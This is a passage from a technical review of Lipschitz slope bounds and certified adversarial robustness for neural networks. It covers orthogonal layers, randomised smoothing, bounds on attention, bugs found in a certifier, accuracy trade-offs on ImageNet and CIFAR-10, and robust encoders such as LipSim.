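Xu and Sivaranjani tested local bounds on a randomly generated network with 30 layers of 128 units. The product of the layers' norms bounded the slope at about 3.07 × 10¹⁰. The derivative at the centre of the ball had a norm of 0.0015, which is a lower bound on the slope. As they shrank the ball from radius 5 to radius 1/3125, the proven bound fell by many orders of magnitude, close to that lower bound. Random deep networks can be almost flat in places, so gains of this size may not carry over to trained ones. On a network trained to classify MNIST digits, the local bounds gave certified radii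 6.14 times larger than the product did, on average over 20 images.

A local bound is valid only inside the ball used to compute it, so it cannot certify a radius larger than the ball's. Enlarging the ball raises this maximum radius but also tends to raise the bound. For large regions, where local and global bounds are nearly the same, Xu and Sivaranjani recommend global methods that take less computation.

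### What a product-certified ReLU network can represent

Tighter estimates help with a finished network, but training for certified robustness usually requires a bound that can be recomputed quickly at every step, which favours the product of per-layer bounds. Huster and colleagues showed that using this product restricts what a ReLU network can learn, though they also proved that classifiers with much stronger Lipschitz guarantees exist.

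The theorem uses the ℓ∞ distance and concerns the slope of a ReLU network's output along a straight line through the input space. If the product of the layer norms is k, the sum of the absolute changes in slope along the line, plus the absolute slopes at its two far ends, is at most 2k. For |x|, the slope changes by 2, from −1 to 1, and the absolute slope at each end is 1. The total is 4, so k must be at least 2 for any ReLU network that represents |x|, whatever its depth or width.

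The gap widens for functions that turn more often. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and m corners has a total of 2m + 2, so its product bound must be at least m + 1, although its steepest slope is still 1. A classifier whose score has to rise and fall many times between nearby classes would have a similar gap.

Huster and colleagues extend the limit to Euclidean distance by claiming that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its ℓ∞ norm. That claim is false in general. For example, a column of two ones has a spectral norm of √2 and an ℓ∞ norm of 1. Brau and colleagues report that *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2019) proves a related limit: norm-constrained ReLU networks cannot represent the absolute value without weakening the gradient.

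Anil and colleagues' remedy was a different activation function, GroupSort, which divides a layer's units into small groups and sorts the values within each group. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it preserves the length of the vector and has slope 1. To compute |x|, a network can turn x into the pair (x, −x), sort it into (|x|, −|x|) and output the first entry. Each step has norm 1 in the ℓ∞ distance, so the product of the norms is 1, which is exactly the slope of |x|. Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks with constrained norms can approximate any Lipschitz function as closely as desired, with a bound no larger than the function's own maximum slope. Brau and colleagues caution that the proof, which is for the ℓ∞ distance, does not transfer directly to the Euclidean distance that most certificates use.

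ReLU can also work if the layer has a different form. A residual layer adds its input to the result of a further computation, and one version with slope at most 1 is

h(x) = x − (2/‖W‖²) · Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b).

With a single input, W = 1 and b = 0, this is x − 2·ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. Flipping the sign gives |x|, with a certified slope bound of 1.

Adding the slopes of the two terms would give a bound of 3, so the proof has to treat them together. If the input changes by Δx and the ReLU outputs change by v, then

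‖Δh‖² ≤ ‖Δx‖² − (4/‖W‖²) · (v · WΔx − ‖v‖²).

The last bracket is the sum over all units of v(u − v), the quantity that LipSDP uses. It is never negative, so the output moves no further than the input. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved in 2025 that ReLU networks made of residual layers with slope at most 1 can approximate any function with slope at most 1 on a closed and bounded set of inputs.

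Both theorems cover functions that output a single number. Brau and colleagues know of no such result for functions that output a vector, as an encoder does. The theorems also show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

### Building the bound into the network

Most designs with a built-in bound give every layer a slope of at most 1, so the product is at most 1 too. Many use orthogonal matrices, which satisfy WᵀW = I and leave every distance unchanged. An orthogonal layer stretches all directions equally, which rules out the mismatch between layers that made the product loose in the first example. Designers can impose the constraint through a penalty, a formula for the weights, or the training algorithm.

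Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, use a penalty. Training minimises the usual loss plus

R(W) = (β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖_F²,

where β sets the strength and ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. The penalty is zero exactly when W is orthogonal. With suitable settings, one training step on the penalty alone changes each singular value s of the matrix, meaning each of its stretching factors, to 1.5s − 0.5s³. Starting from 0.5, four steps give 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. The classification loss pulls the weights elsewhere at the same time, however, so the matrices end up only close to orthogonal. Small excesses multiply across layers: 50 layers with a norm of 1.02 give a bound of about 2.7. A network trained this way therefore still needs a separate calculation of its bound.

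A parameterisation guarantees the constraint by computing the weights W from unconstrained numbers θ. Spectral normalisation divides by the norm:

W = θ / ‖θ‖.

This sets the largest stretching factor to 1 but leaves the others free to be much smaller, so the layer can still shrink some differences between inputs. The Cayley and exponential maps give orthogonal matrices instead. Both start from A = θ − θᵀ, which satisfies Aᵀ = −A:

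W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ (Cayley), or W = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … (exponential).

The exponential exp(A) is orthogonal because its transpose, exp(−A), is also its inverse. In two dimensions, the exponential and the Cayley map both produce rotations, but the Cayley map cannot produce a half turn. More generally, it cannot produce an orthogonal matrix that exactly reverses some direction. The exponential can produce every rotation but no reflection.

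Training requires evaluating the map and differentiating through it at every step. After training, an engineer can usually compute W once and store it. Convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across an image, need more work. One method uses the Fourier transform to turn such a layer into a separate matrix for each frequency, then applies the map to each matrix. This adds two Fourier transforms per layer, both during training and when the network is in use.

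A training algorithm can also keep W orthogonal while updating it directly. An ordinary update would move the matrix off the set of orthogonal matrices, so the algorithm first removes the part of the gradient ∇ℓ that points away from the set:

G = ∇ℓ − W · (Wᵀ∇ℓ + ∇ℓᵀW)/2.

It then multiplies W by a small rotation, with η as the step size:

W_new = W · exp(−η WᵀG).

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used this method to train image classifiers with between one and two billion parameters. Their certified accuracy on ImageNet exceeded that of earlier slope-bounded networks. Large models train with small steps, which keep the exponent small, so a few terms of the series are enough. When the Frobenius norm of the exponent A is below 0.05, Hu and colleagues keep only I + A + A²/2. Multiplying this matrix by its transpose gives I + A⁴/4 instead of I, so each such step can stretch some vectors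 by up to about one part in five million. These errors never shrink a vector, so they accumulate. To correct them, Hu and colleagues replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every pass through the training data.

### Gaussian smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a slope bound for any classifier, including one whose own slope is unknown or infinite. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times and returns the most frequent answer. Let p(x) be the probability that the classifier gives a particular answer on a noisy copy of x, and let Ψ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The function Ψ⁻¹(p(x)) then has a slope of at most 1/σ, whatever the original classifier is. If the two most likely answers have probabilities p_A and p_B, the certified radius is

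R = (σ/2) · (Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B)).

With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is about 0.64.

The formula needs exact probabilities, but a program can only estimate them from a finite number of noisy copies. If 100 copies all receive the same answer, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is at least 0.933, which limits the radius to about 1.5σ. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the limit rises to about 3.8σ. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) reports that evaluations of smoothing use up to 100,000 copies per input and typically accept a 0.1% chance of a false certificate, so we should expect some false certificates in a test set with thousands of inputs. A network with a known slope certifies an input in a single pass, and the result does not depend on chance.

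Smoothing can bound an encoder too, if the system averages the representation over the noise. If the representation's length never exceeds B, the average has a slope of at most √(2/π) · B/σ, or about 0.8B/σ. Again, the system can only estimate this average by sampling. More noise lowers the bound but also blurs the differences the head needs to tell inputs apart.

### Attention

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, process a sequence of vectors called tokens. In a self-attention layer, each token's output is a weighted average of all the tokens, and the weights depend on products between tokens. For n tokens of dimension d stored as the rows of a matrix X, the layer computes

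Att(X) = softmax(X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ / √d) · X W_V,

where W_Q, W_K and W_V are learned matrices and the softmax turns each row of scores into the weights.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in *The Lipschitz constant of self-attention* (2021) that this layer has no global Lipschitz constant. Two tokens that are single numbers, with every learned weight equal to 1, are enough to see why. Let the tokens be 0 and t. The first token's scores are both 0, so its output is the plain average, t/2. If the first token moves from 0 to a small h, its score for the second token becomes ht, and the weight on that token rises by about ht/4. The weight multiplies t, so the output changes at a rate of

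1/2 + t²/4.

The rate is 25.5 at t = 10 and 2,500.5 at t = 100, and it grows without limit.

On a bounded region, t cannot grow indefinitely, so the slope is finite, but it can still be large for long sequences. If every token puts almost all its weight on the same token, moving that token by a distance s moves all n outputs by about s, so the whole output moves by about √n · s. Castin, Ablin and Peyré proved in *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2024) that on any bounded region the slope grows no faster than √n, up to a constant that depends on the region and the weights. Many transformers keep their tokens bounded with layer normalisation, which rescales each token to a standard spread. But the slope of this rescaling grows without limit as a token's entries approach one another, just as normalising a representation to length 1 is unstable near the origin.

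Kim and colleagues replaced the product of two tokens with minus their squared distance. In the example, the second token's weight is then at most e^(−t²), so a distant token has almost no influence. The term that grew as t²/4 is now at most 2t²e^(−t²), which never exceeds 0.74. The bound on the layer still grows with sequence length. LipsFormer (2023) instead replaces every component that lacks a finite slope. It uses scaled cosine similarity for the scores and a normalisation that centres each token without rescaling it.

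LipNeXt does not use attention. Hu and colleagues proved that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the image's edges preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter shifts the image and may reverse its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. This keeps the slope at 1, but unlike in attention, the content of the positions does not affect which ones are combined.

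Brau and colleagues write in their 2026 review that they know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz constraints on transformers more useful for stabilising training than for certification.

### Errors in certification code

A program can compute a valid formula incorrectly. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) examined the code released for GloRo, the method from *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*. They trained an MNIST classifier to 98.45% accuracy with no protection against attacks, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last. This rescaling leaves the true robustness unchanged, as shown in the previous section.

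After enough repetitions, the GloRo certifier certified 98.42% of the 10,000 test images as correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images, so at most about 13% of the test images were both correctly classified and robust.

The cause was one line in the estimate of the spectral norm. GloRo uses power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector v by MᵀM, where M is the layer's matrix, and rescales it to length 1 each time. To avoid dividing by zero, the code divided by the length plus 10⁻⁹. When a layer's weights are very small, the length is far below 10⁻⁹, so the rescaled vector is much too short and the estimated norm is too small. Tobler and colleagues found two other faults:

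- The certifier accepted any output whose scores were all equal, at every radius, although such an input lies exactly on the boundary between answers.
- Rounding could turn the bound for a network with extremely small weights into zero, after which every output passed.

Even when coded correctly, power iteration approaches the norm from below, because its estimate is ‖Mv‖/‖v‖ and no vector can stretch by more than the norm. For example, if a matrix multiplies one coordinate by 1 and the other by 0.9, and the starting vector has equal entries, the estimate after one step is 0.962, though the norm is 1. Over 20 such layers, the product of the estimates is 0.46 instead of 1, which makes every certified radius 2.2 times too large. More steps shrink the error, but stopping early still gives no proven upper bound.

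Tobler and colleagues instead used Gram iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from above. It replaces M with MᵀM n times, takes the Frobenius norm of the result and then takes the square root n times. Every estimate is an upper bound because the Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm. For the same matrix, the estimates after one to four steps are 1.134, 1.046, 1.011 and 1.001.

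The verified certifier is written in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check a proof that the code meets its specification. On an MNIST network trained with the GloRo method, it certified 95.74% of test outputs at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the original code. The original certifier was therefore almost right on a normally trained network, and its faults matter most when someone supplies weights or inputs designed to exploit them. Computing the bounds took 17 minutes for MNIST and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network, but certifying each output then took about 8 milliseconds.

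The verified program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. Its proof also assumes exact real arithmetic, whereas deployed networks round every result. Brau and colleagues raise the same concern about LipNeXt, which trains in reduced precision to save time. Its slope bound therefore depends on the accuracy of the arithmetic throughout.

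## How much accuracy does a small slope cost?

On standard image data sets, a classifier can have a small slope without losing accuracy, because images of different classes lie far enough apart for a gently sloping function to separate them. Current slope-bounded classifiers are still much less accurate than ordinary ones. One with two billion parameters labels 57% of ImageNet test images correctly, while ordinary classifiers passed 80% years ago. The gap comes from loose bounds, networks that are too small, too little training data and, on some tasks, classes that overlap.

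### Separated classes

Suppose a data set has two classes, and any two points with different labels lie more than c apart. Huster and colleagues proved that some function with slope 2/c then classifies every point correctly and keeps its answer under any change smaller than c/2. A short proof uses d₊(x), the distance from x to the nearest positive point, and d₋(x), the distance to the nearest negative point:

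f(x) = (d₋(x) − d₊(x)) / c.

When x moves, d₊ and d₋ each change by at most the length of the move. Their difference changes by at most twice that length, so f has slope at most 2/c. At a positive data point, d₊ is zero and d₋ is more than c, so f is above 1. Moving x by less than c/2 from such a point lowers f by less than (2/c) · (c/2) = 1, so f stays positive. The same argument with the signs reversed covers the negative points.

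Huster and colleagues also measured how far apart the classes are. For 95% of MNIST images, the nearest image with a different label is at least 4.06 away in Euclidean distance, and for 95% of CIFAR-10 images it is at least 4.58 away. A classifier therefore exists that is correct and provably robust on 95% of the CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 2.29, half that distance. Researchers usually test certified classifiers on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, or 0.14, about one sixteenth as large.

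The proof shows that such a function exists, but it doesn't show that training can find one that works on new images. Huster and colleagues warn that their construction is likely to generalise poorly. It gives a score of zero to any input farther than c/2 from every data point, which leaves that input unclassified. The function f above assigns a label nearly everywhere, but it uses the label of the nearest training image in pixel distance, which is a weak way to recognise photographs.

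Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured separation in the ℓ∞ distance, the largest change in any single pixel value. In CIFAR-10, the two closest training images with different labels are 0.212 apart, nearly seven times the usual attack radius of 0.031. If this ratio is above two, a perfectly robust classifier of those images exists. The ratio was about seven for MNIST, three for SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 36 for a subset of ImageNet. For SVHN and the ImageNet subset, they first had to remove a handful of images, some very noisy and others duplicates with conflicting labels. No classifier, whatever its slope, can label both copies of such a duplicate correctly.

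Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not inherent in these tasks. They measured finite data sets, so closer pairs may exist among uncollected images, though none appeared in the test sets.

### Overlapping classes

When classes overlap, making a classifier robust can lower its accuracy, however good the network is. Tsipras and colleagues designed a distribution where this happens, which Yang and colleagues also discuss. In a version with illustrative numbers, the label is +1 or −1. The first feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Another 1,000 features each equal 0.1 times the label plus random noise with standard deviation 1.

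Averaging the 1,000 weak features gives the right answer about 99.9% of the time. But an adversary who can change every feature by 0.2 can move the average from 0.1 to −0.1, which makes this method wrong about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that reads only the first feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, so it is more robust but about five percentage points less accurate when there is no attack.

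The conflict arises only if the adversary can shift each weak feature by at least twice its average. Yang and colleagues reply that the usual attacks on image data sets are much smaller than the distances between classes, so this example does not explain the loss of accuracy on those data sets.

### Decision boundaries and the training loss

Béthune and colleagues proved that slope-bounded networks can represent complicated decision boundaries in classification, contrary to a common objection. If a rule divides the possible inputs into two closed sets, there is a function with slope 1 whose sign matches the rule's classification. One such function is the signed distance to the decision boundary, which is positive on one side and negative on the other. Its certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary, so no classifier that assigns the same classes can have larger certificates.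 They demonstrated this by training a slope-1 network to reproduce the signed distance to a Koch snowflake, a curve with an almost fractal edge.

A small slope restricts a network whose output must match given numbers, as in regression, but a classifier only needs its scores to be in the right order.

Béthune and colleagues attribute part of the poor accuracy in earlier work to the training loss. The usual loss, cross-entropy, turns a score f into a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−τf)), where the temperature τ is normally 1. If two CIFAR-10 images with different labels lie 4.58 apart and the slope is at most 1, their scores can differ by at most 4.58. Scores of 2.29 and −2.29, for example, give each correct label a probability of only 0.91. The loss stays well above zero even though the network classifies both images correctly, so training still favors wider margins on such images over fixing errors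 on harder ones. With τ = 10, the same scores give a probability of practically 1, and training concentrates on the remaining errors.

With such settings tuned, a small slope-1 network reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Raising the temperature τ improves accuracy but shrinks the certified radii of correctly classified images. As τ approaches zero, training maximises the average certified radius, counting the radius of a misclassified image as negative. Béthune and colleagues proved that the best classifier by that measure can be wrong almost half the time, even when the classes do not overlap.

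### Parameters needed to fit noisy labels

A function with a small slope may exist and still be too complex for a network of a given size. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower limit on the slope of any model that fits noisy data closely. For n training examples with d input dimensions and a model with p parameters,

slope of f ≥ (γ/σ) · √(nd/p),

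up to constant and logarithmic factors. Here σ² is the noise level, meaning the average variance of the label once the input is known, and γ is the amount by which the model's mean squared training error falls below σ². The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The labels contain some noise, so σ² is above zero. Without noise, the model class might happen to contain a smooth function that fits perfectly.
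- The model's output changes smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters are not extremely large.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a function with slope L stays within a few multiples of L/√d of its average on nearly all inputs. Gaussian inputs and points spread evenly over a sphere have this property when scaled to a length of about 1, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.

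The proof starts with one fixed function and random labels of +1 and −1. The function can match the labels only if its values are far from its average on many inputs. Isoperimetry implies that the probability of this is about e^(−d/L²) for one input and e^(−nd/L²) for all n. A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about e^(p − nd/L²), which is negligible unless L² is at least about nd/p.

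MNIST has 60,000 training images with 784 pixels each. If γ/σ and the hidden factors all equal 1, a model with 60,000 parameters, about enough to fit the labels, must have a slope of at least √784 = 28. Lowering the slope to 1 takes about 47 million parameters, 784 times as many.

This is compatible with the separation result. The function f built from distances has a small slope, but it must store every training image and label, which takes n(d + 1) numbers, or 47.1 million for MNIST. Bubeck and Sellke use a similar construction to show that their limit is nearly the best possible.

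Bubeck and Sellke also compare the law with experiments, in a discussion they call "highly speculative". Real images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, so they replace d with an effective dimension of 15 to 150 for MNIST, which gives one to ten million parameters. In experiments by Madry and colleagues, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at three million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, more than any slope-bounded network has had.

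The law describes how the slope scales, but its proven constants are too weak to give useful numbers for MNIST. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) restates it with explicit constants, and this version requires nγ² to be at least 4,096 · log(16/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. With γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, that takes about three million examples. The bound also multiplies the square root by γ/512, which would reduce the 28 above to far less than 1.

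The isoperimetry assumption matters less, since *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves related limits without it. A model can also avoid the limit by not fitting the noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level does this, and that earlier experiments found that early stopping helps robustness.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

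The largest slope-bounded image classifiers are the LipNeXt models of Hu and colleagues. Their two-billion-parameter model trained for a radius of 36/255 has 57.0% clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) and 41.2% certified robust accuracy. A second model of the same size, trained for a radius of 1, has 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy.

Both models have a slope of at most 1, so the slope cannot explain the 16-point difference in clean accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained them for different margins, using radii up to 1.5 times each model's test radius. Accuracy falls when the margin is large relative to the slope, and the small network of Béthune and colleagues supports this. It had a slope of 1 and 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, higher than the 85.0% of a LipNeXt model with 256 million parameters that Hu and colleagues trained for large certificates.

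Even the smaller of the two ImageNet radii is a hard target for today's networks, although it permits only slight changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 255, so a radius of 36/255 allows one value to change by 36 levels, or all of them by about 0.65 each.

At radius 1, the previous best slope-bounded model in Hu and colleagues' comparison had 18.8% clean and 14.2% certified accuracy. The improvement is smaller at radius 36/255, where BRONet, an earlier network with 86 million parameters, had reached 40.7% certified accuracy. BRONet was trained with the help of generated images, which LipNeXt did not use on ImageNet. Brau and colleagues mention no later network with higher ImageNet figures in their October 2026 tutorial, but they deliberately do not rank methods by performance.

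### Transformers trained on text

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained language models with a slope bound that held throughout training. They limited the norm of every weight matrix after each training step, removed layer normalisation and rescaled the attention scores. They measured input distance as the largest root-mean-square change in any token's vector, not as the number of edits to the text.

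A model with 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound of 10 predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text. A model with a bound of 10¹¹⁰ came close to the ordinary model, at 36.5%. To match it, Newhouse and colleagues had to allow matrix norms of up to 16 and use four times as much text. This raised the proven bound to 10²⁶⁴, which makes every certified radius effectively zero.

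The bound grows so large because it compounds from layer to layer. A single feed-forward block with two matrices of norm 16 has a bound of 16 × 16 / 1.13, or about 227. The 1.13 comes from a rescaling of the nonlinear function. The bound for an attention block also depends on how large its inputs can get, and that limit rises with depth.

The true slope is probably much smaller than 10²⁶⁴. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, no activation in this model exceeded 160, while the largest in the ordinary model was 148,480. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the model operates far from the worst case. But small activations don't prove that the slope is small, because a function whose values stay between 0 and 160 can still jump from 0 to 160 over a tiny distance.

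Smaller models lost less accuracy. A transformer with two million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline that may not have been well tuned. In another experiment, two simple CIFAR-10 networks with bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8 had about 45% clean accuracy. The network with the lower bound also kept more of its accuracy under attack, which rescaling alone cannot achieve.

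### Separating the causes

Huster and colleagues' experiments on MNIST show the effect of a loose bound. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 units and penalised the product of its layer norms. Increasing the penalty enlarged the certified radii at first, but beyond a certain point it only reduced accuracy. The same happened on the training images, so a lack of data cannot explain it. When they replaced the product with a tighter bound that treats both layers together, the same kind of network achieved better certificates. LipNeXt's orthogonal layers avoid much of this looseness. For the language models, nobody has yet computed a bound tight enough to show how much of the 10²⁶⁴ reflects their actual slope.

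Accuracy also depends on the size of the network, which Hu and colleagues tested on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes at a radius of 1. With 32 layers, widening the network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels multiplied the parameters by 16. This raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, or about 1.8 points of certified accuracy per doubling of parameters. Adding layers helped less: at a width of 2,048, going from 8 to 64 layers raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.9%, and 128 layers brought no further gain. With the total fixed at one billion parameters, 32 layers worked best.

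CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the amount of data becomes the limiting factor. The table shows LipNeXt's results with and without extra training images generated by a diffusion model.

| Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
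| 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without generated images, the larger network has lower certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this kind of decline to robust overfitting, in which a network becomes robust on its training images but not on new ones. Adding generated images to the 256-million-parameter network raised certified accuracy at 108/255 by 11.6 points. Doubling the network's size then added only 0.9 points.

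Class overlap explains little of the remaining gap. All three radii are far below 2.29, and even at that radius, 95% of the images could be both correctly classified and robust, based on Huster and colleagues' distances. Some of the uncertified images may in fact be robust.

Yang and colleagues found an even larger effect of limited data in networks without a slope bound. Their CIFAR-10 network had enough capacity to classify about 93% of the attacked training images correctly, but its accuracy on attacked test images was only 43.5%. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed the gap. With another training method, it raised accuracy on attacked test images from 48.6% to 52.3%.

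Learning a robust classifier can require far more data than learning an accurate one. Prach and Lampert (2024) proved this in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* for a family of tasks in which one fragile feature always reveals the label. Any learner can reach perfect accuracy by using that feature, but an adversary can change it. The other features are robust, and they determine the label through an arbitrary rule that differs from task to task. Every task has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, yet every learning algorithm averages less than 51%.

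An arbitrary rule has to be learned case by case. If the robust features are 30 plus or minus signs, they have about a billion combinations. A million examples cover at most 0.1% of these, and the learner can only guess on the rest, so its robust accuracy is about 50.05%. Real images have more regular structure, and more data does help with them. Brau and colleagues report Prach and Lampert's finding that each doubling of the training set adds about five points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. At that rate, ten times as much data would add about 17 points.

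## How have slope-bounded encoders performed in experiments?

Encoders with a proven slope bound answer correctly far more often under attack than ordinary encoders. However, they are less accurate on unaltered inputs, and their certificates cover only small changes. Training against attacks without any bound has worked on larger and more accurate encoders, but a stronger attack may still defeat them. Almost all of these experiments test only small changes to the input, so they don't show how the encoders respond to larger changes that preserve meaning.

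### LipSim and human judgements of similarity

A perceptual similarity measure estimates how alike two images look to people. DreamSim, one of the most accurate, passes each image through three large encoders: CLIP and OpenCLIP, trained on captioned images, and DINO, trained on images alone. It joins their outputs into one vector per image and computes the distance between two images as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors. In the NIGHT data set, people chose which of two variations looked more like a reference image. DreamSim matches 96.2% of those choices.

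Ghazanfari and colleagues showed that this agreement is fragile. They attacked the reference image with a form of projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes an image in the direction that most increases the error and pulls it back whenever it goes beyond the permitted distance. The table shows the percentage of human choices that each measure still matched after changes of different Euclidean sizes.

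| Measure | Unaltered | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 93.9 | 29.9 | 8.4 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| DINO | 94.5 | 81.9 | 59.0 | 19.3 | 6.4 |
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 46.3 | 16.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| LipSim | 85.6 | 82.9 | 79.8 | 72.2 | 61.8 |

LipSim, their replacement, uses a single network with 20 convolutional and 7 fully connected layers. Each is a residual layer with slope at most 1, similar to the ReLU design from two sections ago. The network then adds a constant vector, which makes the output longer, and scales any output longer than 1 down to length 1. Neither step can increase the distance between two outputs, so the whole encoder has slope at most 1.

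Training has two stages. In the first, the network learns to reproduce DreamSim's vectors on ImageNet photographs, without using their labels. It sees each photograph with its original colours and with randomly altered ones, which teaches it to rely less on colour. In the second stage, it learns from the human choices in NIGHT, with a loss that encourages a wider gap between the two candidates' distances from the reference, until the gap reaches 0.5. DreamSim's training used a gap of 0.05.

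The certified radius is the margin divided by the distance between the two candidates' representations. With a training gap of 0.5, LipSim matches 82.9% of human choices on unaltered images. Its certified score is 66.4% at a radius of 36/255, 44.9% at 72/255 and 23.5% at 108/255. With a training gap of 0.2, it matches 85.6% of human choices on unaltered images, but its certified score at 108/255 is only 11.2%.

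If the two answers are equally common, always picking the first candidate gives a certified score of 50% at every radius. LipSim's score falls below this baseline at a radius of 72/255, or 0.28.

The version with a gap of 0.2 matched 82.9% of choices after an attack of length 0.5, but its certified score was only 11.2% at the smaller radius of 0.42. The true robust score lies between the certified score and the score under attack, and here that range is wide. The score under attack also depends on which attack is used. When Ghazanfari and colleagues let every pixel value change by up to 0.03, LipSim scored 75.3% under ordinary PGD but 15.2% under the stronger version.

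The LipSim paper also reports a more direct attack, which changed 500 ImageNet images by a Euclidean distance of up to 1 to move their representations as far as possible. The average DreamSim distance between an image and its altered copy was about 0.6, while LipSim's distances stayed close to zero. Both metrics use a distance that, for vectors of length 1, equals half the squared Euclidean distance, so LipSim's slope bound alone would have allowed distances of up to 0.5. Most of LipSim's advantage in this test therefore goes beyond what the bound guarantees and comes from how the trained network behaves.

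LipSim loses some ability to tell images apart. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, classifying each image by a vote among its ten nearest training images is 85.3% accurate with LipSim's representations and 99.0% accurate with DreamSim's. LipSim's certificates are also weaker on unfamiliar data. On BAPPS, where people compared artificially distorted copies of an image, LipSim matched 74.3% of their choices, with 31.2% certified at 36/255.

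On BAPPS, LipSim also did worse than R-LPIPS, a similarity measure that was trained to resist attacks but has no slope bound. After an attack of length 1, R-LPIPS scored 72.4% and LipSim 60.1%. On NIGHT, LipSim did better, scoring 80.0% to R-LPIPS's 58.5%. Each measure outscored the other on the data set it was trained on, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the slope bound from the effect of the training data.

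### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns without labels. Its encoder turns an input into a normal distribution over codes, with a mean and a spread, and its decoder turns a code sampled from that distribution into an approximate copy of the input. Training rewards accurate copies and keeps the distributions close to a standard normal. Other systems often use the encoder's mean as a representation of the input.

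Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders*, traced the fragility of these representations to the training objective. They built a small VAE in which every possible input has its own encoder parameters. The objective weights each input by how often it occurs in the training data, so the parameters of an input that never occurs keep their arbitrary starting values. After training, the decoder was smooth but the encoder was not, even though the model fitted the data well. A real network shares parameters across inputs, so training does affect its output between data points, but the objective still does not reward stability there.

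For each training image, their remedy uses PGD to search nearby for the altered image whose code distribution differs most from the original's. An added penalty then trains the encoder to bring the two distributions closer, leaving the decoder's objective unchanged. This makes the encoder less sensitive around the training images but does not guarantee a slope bound.

Cemgil and colleagues froze encoders trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and trained a separate linear head for each of 17 attributes. They then attacked every head within a radius of 0.1, the same radius used in training. With the ordinary VAE, accuracy under attack was 0% for all 17 attributes. With the smoothed encoder, it ranged from 86.5% for baldness to 0.6% for lipstick, with smiling at 1.1%. Accuracy on unaltered images was nearly the same for both encoders.

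All 17 heads use the same representation, so differences in the encoder's slope cannot explain this range. Much of it is probably due to how common each attribute is. About 98% of CelebA faces are not bald, so a head that always predicted "not bald" would be about as accurate as the trained heads, and no attack could change its prediction. Smiling and unsmiling faces are about equally common, so a head has to use the representation to tell them apart. Attacks reduced accuracy on smiling from 85.7% to almost zero. The high figures for rare attributes are therefore weak evidence that the encoder preserves meaning.

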